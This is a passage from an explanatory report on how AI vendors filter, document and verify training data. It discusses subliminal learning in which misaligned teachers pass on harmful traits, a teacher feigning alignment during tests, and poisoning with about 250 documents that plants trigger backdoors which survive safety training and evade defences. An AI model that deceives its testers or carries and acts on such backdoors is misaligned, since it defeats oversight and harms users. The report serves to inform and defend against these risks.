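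The best token classifier disagreed with the researchers' own imperfect labels about 11% of the time. When the researchers added more label errors at random, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by flagging more text, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

Some people worry that a model must know about a harmful subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A filter can evidently change how later safety training works, so a vendor should test the two together.

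### Larger models and other kinds of harm

Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models in Rathi and Radford's tests. Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in models trained on protein sequences. They left virus proteins out of the training data for models with up to 3 billion parameters, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. They also cite a 2026 study that found the trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

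The protein filter was cheap to undo, though. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing sequences cost $47 to $79 in computing and restored its ability to predict virus proteins. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models, but most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to restrict access to the data or the models.

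Extrapolating from these trends to the models that vendors sell is risky. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. In that case, the 10,000 documents left over in the earlier example would matter more as models improved. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need more thorough filtering. They also cite OpenAI's finding that a filter it tried on its open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective.

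Bengio and colleagues report that filtering also seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which can be removed, while a model can pick up toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests from almost anywhere. In two earlier studies that they discuss, models trained on data with less toxic content were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. A filter's success in reducing knowledge of virology is therefore weak evidence that a similar filter would make a chatbot more polite. Filters that judge content also miss subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data with no obvious connection to it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution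 Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, found that tracing the data responsible is unreliable.

### What developers publish about their filters

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developer removed duplicates, pornography and unnecessary or sensitive personal data from the pretraining data. It also says that future filtering "will include tailored proactive detection for individual harms", which suggests that the present filter had no separate detectors for subjects such as weapons. Its description of the filtering gives no recall or false-positive rate, no share of documents removed and no comparison with an unfiltered model. Anthropic's brief account of its filtering in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is just as hard to evaluate.

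For some time, developers have usually disclosed little about how they filter training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method or how they judged the result. Casper and colleagues complain that such omissions make it hard to tell why some filters succeed and others, like the one on gpt-oss, fail.

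Developers have a good reason to keep the list of removed documents secret, since it would help an attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to error rates. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter removed but still published the share of data it removed, its recall, and the scores of the matching model trained on unfiltered data.

### The LAION-5B dataset

Outsiders can sometimes check a filter when the dataset is public. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web links to images with captions, which developers used to train image generators. LAION had screened the list for illegal images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it still included links to child sexual abuse material, with more than 1,000 confirmed cases. LAION withdrew the dataset and worked with child-protection organisations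 to clean it. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, which leaves out 2,236 links that matched those organisations' lists.

That is fewer than one link in two million, so a filter could have classified nearly every image correctly and still missed all of this material. Thiel found it largely by comparing digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, a method that works well for images already on record but can't find new ones. The clean release also did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old one. If a vendor says that its dataset "has been cleaned", the buyer should ask whether it was cleaned before or after the vendor trained the model it is selling.

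### What a good cleaning claim can support

A well-supported claim might read: "We filtered the data at every stage of training for knowledge of this subject. On a labelled sample of our own web data, the filter caught 98% of the unwanted documents and removed 3% of the harmless ones. A small model trained on the filtered data scored 26% on a test of the subject. The same model trained on unfiltered data scored 36%, and guessing would score 25%." These figures are invented, but O'Brien and colleagues published most of the same kinds of information about their own models. Testing a small model is a compromise, because few vendors would train their largest model twice to satisfy a customer. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models under a computing contract worth $476,000, and those models are tiny by commercial standards.

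With such evidence, a buyer could reasonably believe that the model knows much less about the subject than it otherwise would, with some doubt about whether the result holds at full size. Filtering is most useful to a company that plans to run an open-weight model on its own computers and fine-tune it on harmless documents. It is less useful if the product can search the web or read files that users upload, because the model may then find the information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a vendor could take advantage of this by selling a filtered model and connecting it to a restricted library only for customers it trusts.

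Even excellent recall can't support a claim of complete absence, such as "the training set contains no patient records". A filter that catches 98% of patient records misses one in fifty, and a single record may be enough to harm the patient. The vendor would have a stronger case if it had never collected data from places that hold such records and could show where all of its data came from.

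## Why data that passes inspection can still teach bad behaviour

A filter removes documents based on their content. This works for keeping a model from learning virology, because the knowledge is in the text. But a model can also learn bad behaviour from text that looks harmless, or from a few hundred documents among many millions. A vendor could therefore inspect its training data carefully, report the results honestly and still sell a model that behaves badly.

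### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task sometimes changes how it behaves everywhere else. When the change is for the worse, researchers call it emergent misalignment. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early findings. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a task such as writing insecure code could make a model broadly misaligned. Another team then found the effect in several model families and sizes. Some changes are merely odd. For example, models fine-tuned on outdated bird names start to write as if it were the 19th century.

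A programmer who reviewed the insecure code would spot the security flaws, but would probably expect them only to produce a model that writes insecure code. A filter for weapons or abuse would let the code through, and hardly anyone would think to remove a list of old bird names. The developer needs to know how a model will generalise from the examples, and the surest way to find out is to train one and test it.

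### Subliminal learning

Developers often make a cheaper model by distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. They usually filter the teacher's outputs first. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can acquire the teacher's traits even from outputs that have no apparent connection to those traits. Their full paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

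In the main experiment, the researchers told a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw away every answer that contained anything except numbers in a strict format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining numbers, without the owl instruction, and asked it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the paper, student models named their teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Control students, whose teacher had no favourite, named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. The control matters because training on thousands of number lists could by itself change how a model answers questions about animals.

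Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could spread in the same way. They had a misaligned teacher write number lists, and also removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from one student's advice to a user who was fed up with her husband. The 60% figure applies only to favourite animals and trees, not to harmful answers.

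A third experiment is closer to what developers do. The teacher, which was misaligned after training on insecure code, wrote out its reasoning on maths problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning showed no sign of misalignment. A student trained on these solutions became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

To check whether the filters had been too weak, the researchers asked language models to look for the hidden trait in the data, with and without examples to learn from, and read many of the number lists themselves. None of these checks reliably revealed the trait. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) later trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing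 and 1 is perfect.

### Why the starting point matters

Number lists from GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained a coded reference to owls, a different model might have learned it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and Cloud and colleagues suggest that this is because OpenAI trained both from the same saved copy. The signal seems to be a pattern that affects only models with the same origin.

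The researchers also proved that if a student and a teacher start from the same weights, a single, sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount *d*, which is a long list of numbers. Let *J* be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction *JᵀJd*. The dot product of this direction with *d* is |*Jd*|², which can't be negative because it is a square, so the step does not move the student away from the teacher. This holds whatever the outputs are about. It does require the shared start,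 because otherwise the two models' outputs would also differ for reasons unrelated to *d*.

The researchers tested the idea outside language with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits although its training included no pictures of digits and none of the teacher's outputs that stand for digits.

The theorem covers only a single training step, while fine-tuning takes many, and a student can move towards its teacher without moving far enough to pick up a noticeable trait. So the theorem helps explain subliminal learning, but we need experiments to show how often it happens.

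### How often it happens

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the main finding on models whose weights are public. They couldn't repeat the original experiment exactly because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning of the GPT-4.1 models. The effect varied a lot by model and trait. Qwen students named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher prompted to love him, compared with 0.06% for the control. But after training on numbers from teachers prompted to love dogs or tigers, Qwen students named those animals less often than the control did. Mistral's Ministral model showed almost no effect with any trait.

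The sharpest challenge comes from Nief and colleagues, who argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of a fine-tuning method called LoRA. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which takes much less computation. In the open-weight models they tested, the effect was strongest when the additional set was of medium size, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

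The effect also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student, trained with the model's default system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the researchers tested it with the same prompt. When they removed the prompt, the rate fell to 13%, not far above the 9% baseline. The trait is therefore fragile, but a tester who uses a different system prompt from the customer's could miss it.

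Nief and colleagues make a good case that subliminal learning isn't a universal property of distillation. But they can't rule out subliminal learning in commercial models, because the strongest results came through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose. They also note that LoRA is common in fine-tuning services for customers. If they are right, a company that adapts a model through such a service may be at more risk than a developer that retrains all the weights.

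Most of this research uses simple traits, such as favourite animals, and a complicated one, such as a plan to deceive, may not transfer as easily. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) also notes that most experiments give the teacher its trait through an instruction or by directly altering its internal activity, and cites evidence that students pick up less of a trait that the teacher acquired through fine-tuning. A faulty teacher at a real company would probably have acquired its fault in training, so its students might pick up less of it than these experiments suggest.

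Other experiments suggest that the problem is broader than the original set-up showed. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's trait sometimes led to a different trait in the student, so a developer who tests only for the teacher's trait could miss the effect. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student only on its own outputs, each scored by a judge model, and the judge's hidden trait still reached the student. Someone inspecting that training text would find only the student's own words, because the judge contributed only the scores.

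### Paraphrases

Developers train models on far more prose than number lists. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested whether a teacher could pass on a trait by rewording someone else's sentences. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and asked it for faithful paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model scored how well each paraphrase kept the original meaning. The researchers discarded paraphrases that scored 0.95 or less out of 1, as well as any that contained words associated with the animal.

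They then fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples and asked each copy 50 questions about its favourite animal, repeating each question 200 times. For dolphins and eagles, they repeated the experiment with sentences that insulted the animal, such as a claim that dolphins are ugly. The table shows how many percentage points more often the student named the animal than a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher without a favourite.

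| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Sentences that insult the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 | – |

The insults made little difference. The control rules out the possibility that the student mentioned dolphins more simply because it had read about them so often. Students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults named dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training, a difference small enough to be chance.

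The teachers may still have softened some insults. After another model rechecked the paraphrases, Gisler and colleagues read the ones it flagged and found seven softened or reversed insults about dolphins, or 0.3% of the accepted examples. That is probably too few to explain an 18-point increase. But the researchers didn't have people check the paraphrases in general, and they tested only one model and only animals. Just two of the five results were strong. The experiment is good evidence that a check on meaning can fail, but it is too limited to show how often one would fail in practice.

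### Looking for the responsible data

If reading the data doesn't help, a developer might use training data attribution to trace the behaviour back to the examples that caused it. Each training example pushes the model's weights in some direction, and attribution methods compare this with the direction that would make the model show the behaviour. An example that pushes the same way gets a high score, whatever it is about.

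Weckbecker and colleagues tried three attribution methods on three models with one billion to seven billion parameters, and concluded that attribution is unreliable as a filter. GradCos measures how closely the two directions match. GradCos-diff subtracts the average match for 16 other animals, to remove whatever is common to animals in general. EK-FAC also adjusts for how sensitive the model is to changes in each direction. The researchers ranked the training data by each score, retrained models on different parts of the ranking and measured how often the retrained models named the target animal.

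A Qwen model trained on only the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC ranked highest for dogs showed the whole effect, but the ranking was much less useful for elephants on the same model. On OLMo, ranking whole examples was barely better than chance except for dogs. The researchers found no consistent explanation for these differences. Picking out individual tokens usually worked better than removing whole examples, probably because a few influential tokens are scattered across many number lists.

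A rival method did better at the token level by finding the places where teachers with different favourites would have written different numbers, but the developer needs those other teachers to make the comparison. The attribution methods have a similar problem, because the developer must first specify the behaviour to trace. A developer who already suspects that a model strongly favours dogs can test for that directly by asking it about dogs.

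Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) claim in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* that their method, STIFLE, can detect a trait without the developer knowing what it is. STIFLE looks at changes in the model's weights instead of at the data. The developer has one teacher write datasets for several different tasks, fine-tunes the same base model separately on each, and records how the weights change. If the teacher passes on a trait whatever it writes about, every set of changes should contain that trait to about the same degree. Skills should vary more, since a summarising task and a maths task need different ones.

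STIFLE therefore favours consistent changes over large ones. In effect, it divides the average size of each component by its variance. Suppose a trait has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 across the datasets, while a skill has an average of 5 and a variance of 5. The average alone would make the skill look five times as important. After the division, the trait scores 100 and the skill scores 1.

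The researchers tried this on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks. For each task they evaluated, they estimated the trait from the other nine. Removing the estimated component eliminated the animal preference with almost no loss of performance on the task. Exaggerating it made the model mention the animal when asked unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, so a developer could identify the trait without guessing.

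This is a more promising result than Weckbecker and colleagues', but the test was easier. Egan and colleagues used the same instruction to create the trait in every dataset, so they had good reason to expect the consistency their method needs. They tested only animal preferences, on one model with one LoRA setting. They acknowledge that they have not yet explored traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors. STIFLE always produces an answer, even if the teacher has no unwanted trait, so a person has to judge whether the result is a trait or just a common skill.

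The two findings are compatible because Weckbecker and colleagues tried to identify which examples to delete, while Egan and colleagues tried to remove the damage after training. Neither finding justifies certifying a dataset. A vendor that had used STIFLE could say it looked for a consistent trait from a particular teacher and removed what it found. Few buyers could repeat the check, because they would need the teacher's datasets and the base model's weights.

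### Data poisoning

The experiments described so far reproduced a developer's mistake. An attacker can also cause bad behaviour on purpose by planting documents in the training data, which is called data poisoning. Pretraining data is vulnerable because much of it comes from public websites, where anyone can publish.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the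 training data. The documents were designed to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

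If a vendor reports only its filter's recall, the percentage of poisoned documents it catches, a buyer can't tell whether the filter would stop an attack. Suppose the filter catches 90%. If an attacker planted 500 poisoned documents, about 50 would remain, fewer than the number that failed to poison models in the study. If the attacker planted 5,000, about 500 would remain, which was enough to poison every model in the study.

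The figure of 250 applies to a simple and fairly harmless backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did test a more serious backdoor in fine-tuning, which made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Its success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But an attacker would find it much harder to add examples to a company's fine-tuning data than to publish a web page.

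The study also left open whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the safety training that commercial models go through. In a separate experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of three models, then trained them on clean data to follow instructions, behave safely and use computer tools, but the backdoors survived. The largest of these models had four billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much bigger models that vendors sell.

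Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the defender can then examine both the data and the finished model. That advantage helps little if the defender can't recognise the poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) reports an attack that survived 11 defences based on inspecting or altering the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The attack also worked when the model that produced the data was different from the model trained on it, so a vendor can't assume that using unrelated models makes it safe. The paper recommends that developers also audit the finished model and examine its internal workings.

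### Why the data's origin matters

Inspecting training data can't show that a model will behave well. Behavioural tests can also miss hidden traits, because testers may not think to ask about them or may never try the input that triggers them.

Knowing where the data came from can help to identify risks that inspection misses. Cloud and colleagues conclude in the *Nature* paper that safety evaluations may need to cover "the origins of models and training data and the processes used to create them". Suppose a vendor says that it trained a model on maths solutions written by another of its models, after removing anything harmful. Subliminal learning is most likely when the two models started from the same base. The buyer should ask which model wrote the solutions, whether it shared a base with the product and how the vendor tested it.

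Testing the teacher may reveal more than testing its data. A teacher's misalignment might show in conversation even though nobody could detect it in the number lists it produced. Gisler and colleagues suggest that developers test the teacher and also keep track of which model produced which data. However, Cloud and colleagues warn that a teacher that only pretends to be aligned might behave well during testing.

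Knowing where data came from helps less against a deliberate attack through web pages, because a vendor can record the address of every page it collected and still not know who wrote the page or why. Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Live Science that he expects accidents to be more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. If he is right, records of which model was trained on which model's outputs would be especially valuable, since companies already have this information about their own models and only need to keep it.

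The records would have to cover earlier teachers as well as the most recent one. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, traits that reached the first student in a chain of models faded only slowly as each model trained the next. A developer that finds a fault in an old model may therefore need to check that model's students and their students.

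## Records and proofs of what a model was trained on

A developer's records of its training data help a buyer only if the buyer can see them and has some reason to believe them. Most buyers see only a short public summary, which they have to take on trust. Stronger evidence is possible, but it costs more and requires the vendor to reveal more.

### Public summaries in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of the training content. The duty took effect in August 2025 for new models, while providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) supplies the form. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but need not cover documents the model looks up while in use.

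Providers must give more detail about public sources than private ones. They must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. For web pages they collected themselves, they must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. For licensed data, they only have to disclose that they used it and what type it is. They report the amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, and they can describe how they removed illegal content without giving the filter's error rates.

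The question about synthetic data may be the most useful one for safety, because buyers can learn from the answer which other models to ask about. Providers must name the models on the market whose outputs they trained on, and give some information about any others.

In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI chose the template's highest range for text, images, audio and video, and named one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Commission asks for domain names, such as "example.com", but OpenAI gave types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. This looks like less than the template requires, but that is for the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, to decide.

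OpenAI's answer on synthetic data is better. It named GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as teachers and stated that GPT-6 Astra isn't a modified version of an earlier model. This makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra shares a base with its teachers, and so less likely that subliminal learning occurred. But OpenAI also used internal and third-party models that it didn't name.

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller providers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored all five with a set of 242 questions. The Swiss model family Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft had answered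 a question about whether it used public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The researchers weren't sure that Microsoft meant the document to be a public summary.

These scores measure how well each provider filled in the form. The researchers did not compare the answers with the training data itself. Bria AI, which reported training only on licensed data, got 87% for transparency even though the template requires little disclosure about such data.

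Enforcement seems to have prompted some companies to act. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) July 29, four days before the AI Office could start enforcing the rules. In late August the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office can demand documents and fine companies. But the European Commission says it will not check whether specific content was in the training data, so the regulator could accept an inaccurate summary.

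### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has required similar disclosures since January 2026, for generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics developers must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points and whether the data contains personal information. Developers must also disclose whether they cleaned the data and why. But the law requires only a "high-level summary" and provides no template.

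OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs. On data cleaning, OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information and uses "a variety of techniques to process our datasets". A buyer can't tell from this whether OpenAI filtered out anything dangerous. Anthropic's first filing was similarly broad, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to base their filings on these two.

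A buyer can at least compare a company's filings. In its California filing, OpenAI says it started collecting data in about 2018. In its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, it says the collection period for crawled data began in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. Both dates could be right if the earlier one covers web pages that someone else had saved, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either filing.

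Elon Musk's xAI has sued to block the California law, arguing that it compels speech, forces the company to give up trade secrets and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker points out. An appeals court heard the case on November 18, and *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position. They had not published a decision by November 28. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad win for xAI could also endanger AI disclosure laws in other states.

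### Datasheets, bills of materials and signatures

Companies that build on each other's models and datasets need more detailed records than the public does. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that dataset creators answer a standard list of questions about why they made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what people should not use it for.

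A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. Software companies use these lists to find which of their products contain a faulty piece of code. A bill of materials for AI also lists the models and datasets behind a product, with their versions, licences and origins. When LAION withdrew its image dataset in December 2023, a company with complete bills of materials could have looked up which of its products depended on the dataset. But suppliers write these lists themselves, and if a supplier had left the dataset off, the search would have missed that product.

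A digital signature lets customers detect tampering with a file. The vendor computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs the hash with a secret key. A customer who downloads the file can compute the hash again and check the signature with the vendor's public key. If the check succeeds, the file is the one that the vendor signed.

A vendor's signature on a model file doesn't show that the file is harmless. If an attacker plants documents in the training data and the vendor trains on them unknowingly, the vendor will sign a model with a backdoor, and every customer's signature check will succeed. A signed dataset can likewise contain anything. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive the file, so they can't check its signature.

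A vendor can also sign a statement that gives the hash of a model and the hash of the dataset it was trained on. If the vendor later shows an auditor a cleaner dataset, the auditor can detect the switch because the dataset's hash won't match the one in the statement. But the signature doesn't prove that the vendor trained that model on that dataset.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular document was in its training data. Language models usually predict text from their training data a little better than similar new text. A tester who can see the probability the model assigns to each word can measure how well the model predicts the document, then compare the result with those for similar documents that the developer can't have used.

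The difference between how a model responds to documents it was trained on and how it responds to other documents is often too small to be useful, because developers train large models on enormous datasets and may use each document only once. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues tested several methods on the Pythia models, whose public training data let them check the results. In most settings, the methods did barely better than guessing. Some seemed to work only because the documents outside the training set were newer, so the methods were detecting the documents' age.

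Suppose a hospital tests whether a vendor's model was trained on any of its 10,000 patient records, using a method that wrongly flags 1% of documents the model wasn't trained on. Even if the vendor used none of the records, the hospital should expect about 100 to be flagged. It also can't be sure that the false positive rate is 1%, because measuring it properly would require a copy of the model trained without the records. If the test flags nothing, the vendor may still have used some of the records, since these methods miss many documents that were in the training data.

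A publisher can get much better evidence that a model was trained on a document by preparing before the document goes online. The publisher could generate 1,000 random sentences of the same kind, pick one at random and include only that one in the document. If a model wasn't trained on the document, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will assign the published sentence a higher probability than any of the other 999. The unpublished sentences provide a baseline, because they show what probabilities the model assigns to similar text that wasn't in its training data. The test can't show that a vendor didn't use the document, because a sentence that appeared only once in the training data may have no detectable effect on the model.

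### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model's weights. They build on proof of learning, in which the developer hands over saved copies of the model and the verifier repeats parts of the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how an organisation that licenses data could use this to check that a developer trained on nothing else. Combined, the two approaches would work roughly as follows:

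1. Before training, the vendor gives the verifier hashes of its data and code, and commits to a random seed. The seed is a number that determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Fixing it in advance stops the vendor from starting with a model that it has already trained on something else.
2. During training, the vendor regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and whatever else it would need to resume from that point. It also records which examples it used between one checkpoint and the next.
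3. The vendor gives the verifier access to the data, the checkpoints and these records.
4. The verifier loads a checkpoint, trains it on the listed examples and compares the result with the next checkpoint. It has to allow for small differences, because different chips can round numbers differently. A large difference means that the vendor's account is false.
5. The verifier confirms that the last checkpoint is the model on sale.

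Repeating every segment would cost as much as training the model again, so the verifier would normally repeat only a sample. Suppose the vendor divided its training into 1,000 segments and gave a false account of 50 of them. If the verifier repeats 60 random segments, the chance of missing all the false ones is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 5%. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the check would cost about $6 million in computing.

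Choi and colleagues also found a test that doesn't require retraining. Models temporarily overfit, meaning they predict an example unusually well for a while after training on it. The verifier can run each checkpoint on the examples the vendor claims to have just used and look for this effect. Membership inference is harder because the tester usually has only the finished model, in which the effect has mostly faded.

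In experiments, Choi and colleagues caught many kinds of cheating, including every known attack on proof of learning. If a vendor claims to have trained on licensed books that it never used, for example, the checkpoints won't show the temporary improvement on those books that training on them would cause. If it invents checkpoints to fit a false account of training, training from one checkpoint won't produce the next.

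A vendor that secretly adds a small amount of data is much harder to catch. The overfitting test works only on examples that the verifier knows to look for. As few as 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues, and a vendor could fit that many into one segment. A verifier who repeated 60 of the 1,000 segments would have only a 6% chance of including the altered one, and even then might mistake a small change in the weights for a rounding difference.

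The procedure also can't show that the data is harmless or that the vendor obtained it honestly. A vendor can pass every step even if an attacker's documents were in the dataset from the start.

Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* notes that developers may hesitate to reveal their weights and training records, so the verifier would probably have to be a regulator or a trusted outside company. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) described research on training proofs as "nascent" and criticized developers for making general claims that nobody could verify. OpenAI's California and GPT-6 Astra filings still contain no training proofs.

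Cryptographers are developing zero-knowledge proofs of training, which would let a vendor prove that it trained a model as claimed without revealing the data or weights. These proofs are far too slow for commercial models. Kaizen, a system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and need a huge number of steps.

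### Models with public training data

A few developers publish the training data itself. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI does this for its OLMo models, and the research group EleutherAI did it for Pythia. Most other models described as open are only open-weight, meaning that their weights are public but their training data is not.

If a model's training text is public, a hospital can search it for patients' names instead of guessing from the model's behaviour whether they appear in it. A buyer worried about weapons information can run its own filter on the documents and count what the developer missed. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data.

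When a developer publishes its training data, buyers still have to trust that the data is complete. EleutherAI made this easier to check for its Pythia models by releasing 154 checkpoints of each, along with the exact order of the training data. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun a segment of the training.

Public data also lets outsiders find problems that the buyer would never have thought to look for, such as the abuse images in LAION-5B. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) cites a discovery of this kind in defence of California's disclosure law, AB 2013. But a summary written under that law wouldn't have revealed the LAION-5B images, because developers don't have to list individual items.

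Even a complete corpus doesn't reveal traits hidden in harmless-looking text. Developers also have reasons not to publish their data, which may contain personal information, dangerous knowledge or copyrighted books. Models with public training data are usually less capable than the best commercial ones, so a buyer may have to choose between being able to inspect the data and getting better performance.

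| Means | What it can prove | Who can use it today |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | What the vendor claims about its data | Anyone, if the vendor has published one |
| Datasheet or bill of materials | What the supplier recorded about a dataset or product | Customers whose suppliers provide one |
| Signature | That a file is unchanged since the vendor signed it | Anyone who receives the signed file |
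| Membership inference | Rarely more than a suspicion, unless someone planted random text in advance | Testers who can see the model's word probabilities |
| Proof of training data | That the vendor's account of the repeated segments is accurate | Mainly researchers, or a verifier with the vendor's full cooperation |
| Public corpus | Whether particular text is in the published data | Anyone, for the few models that have one |

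## Testing a model's behaviour against an attacker

Testers have to play the attacker to find out how a model responds to someone trying to misuse it. This is called adversarial testing, and it includes red-teaming and tests that run a prepared list of attacks.

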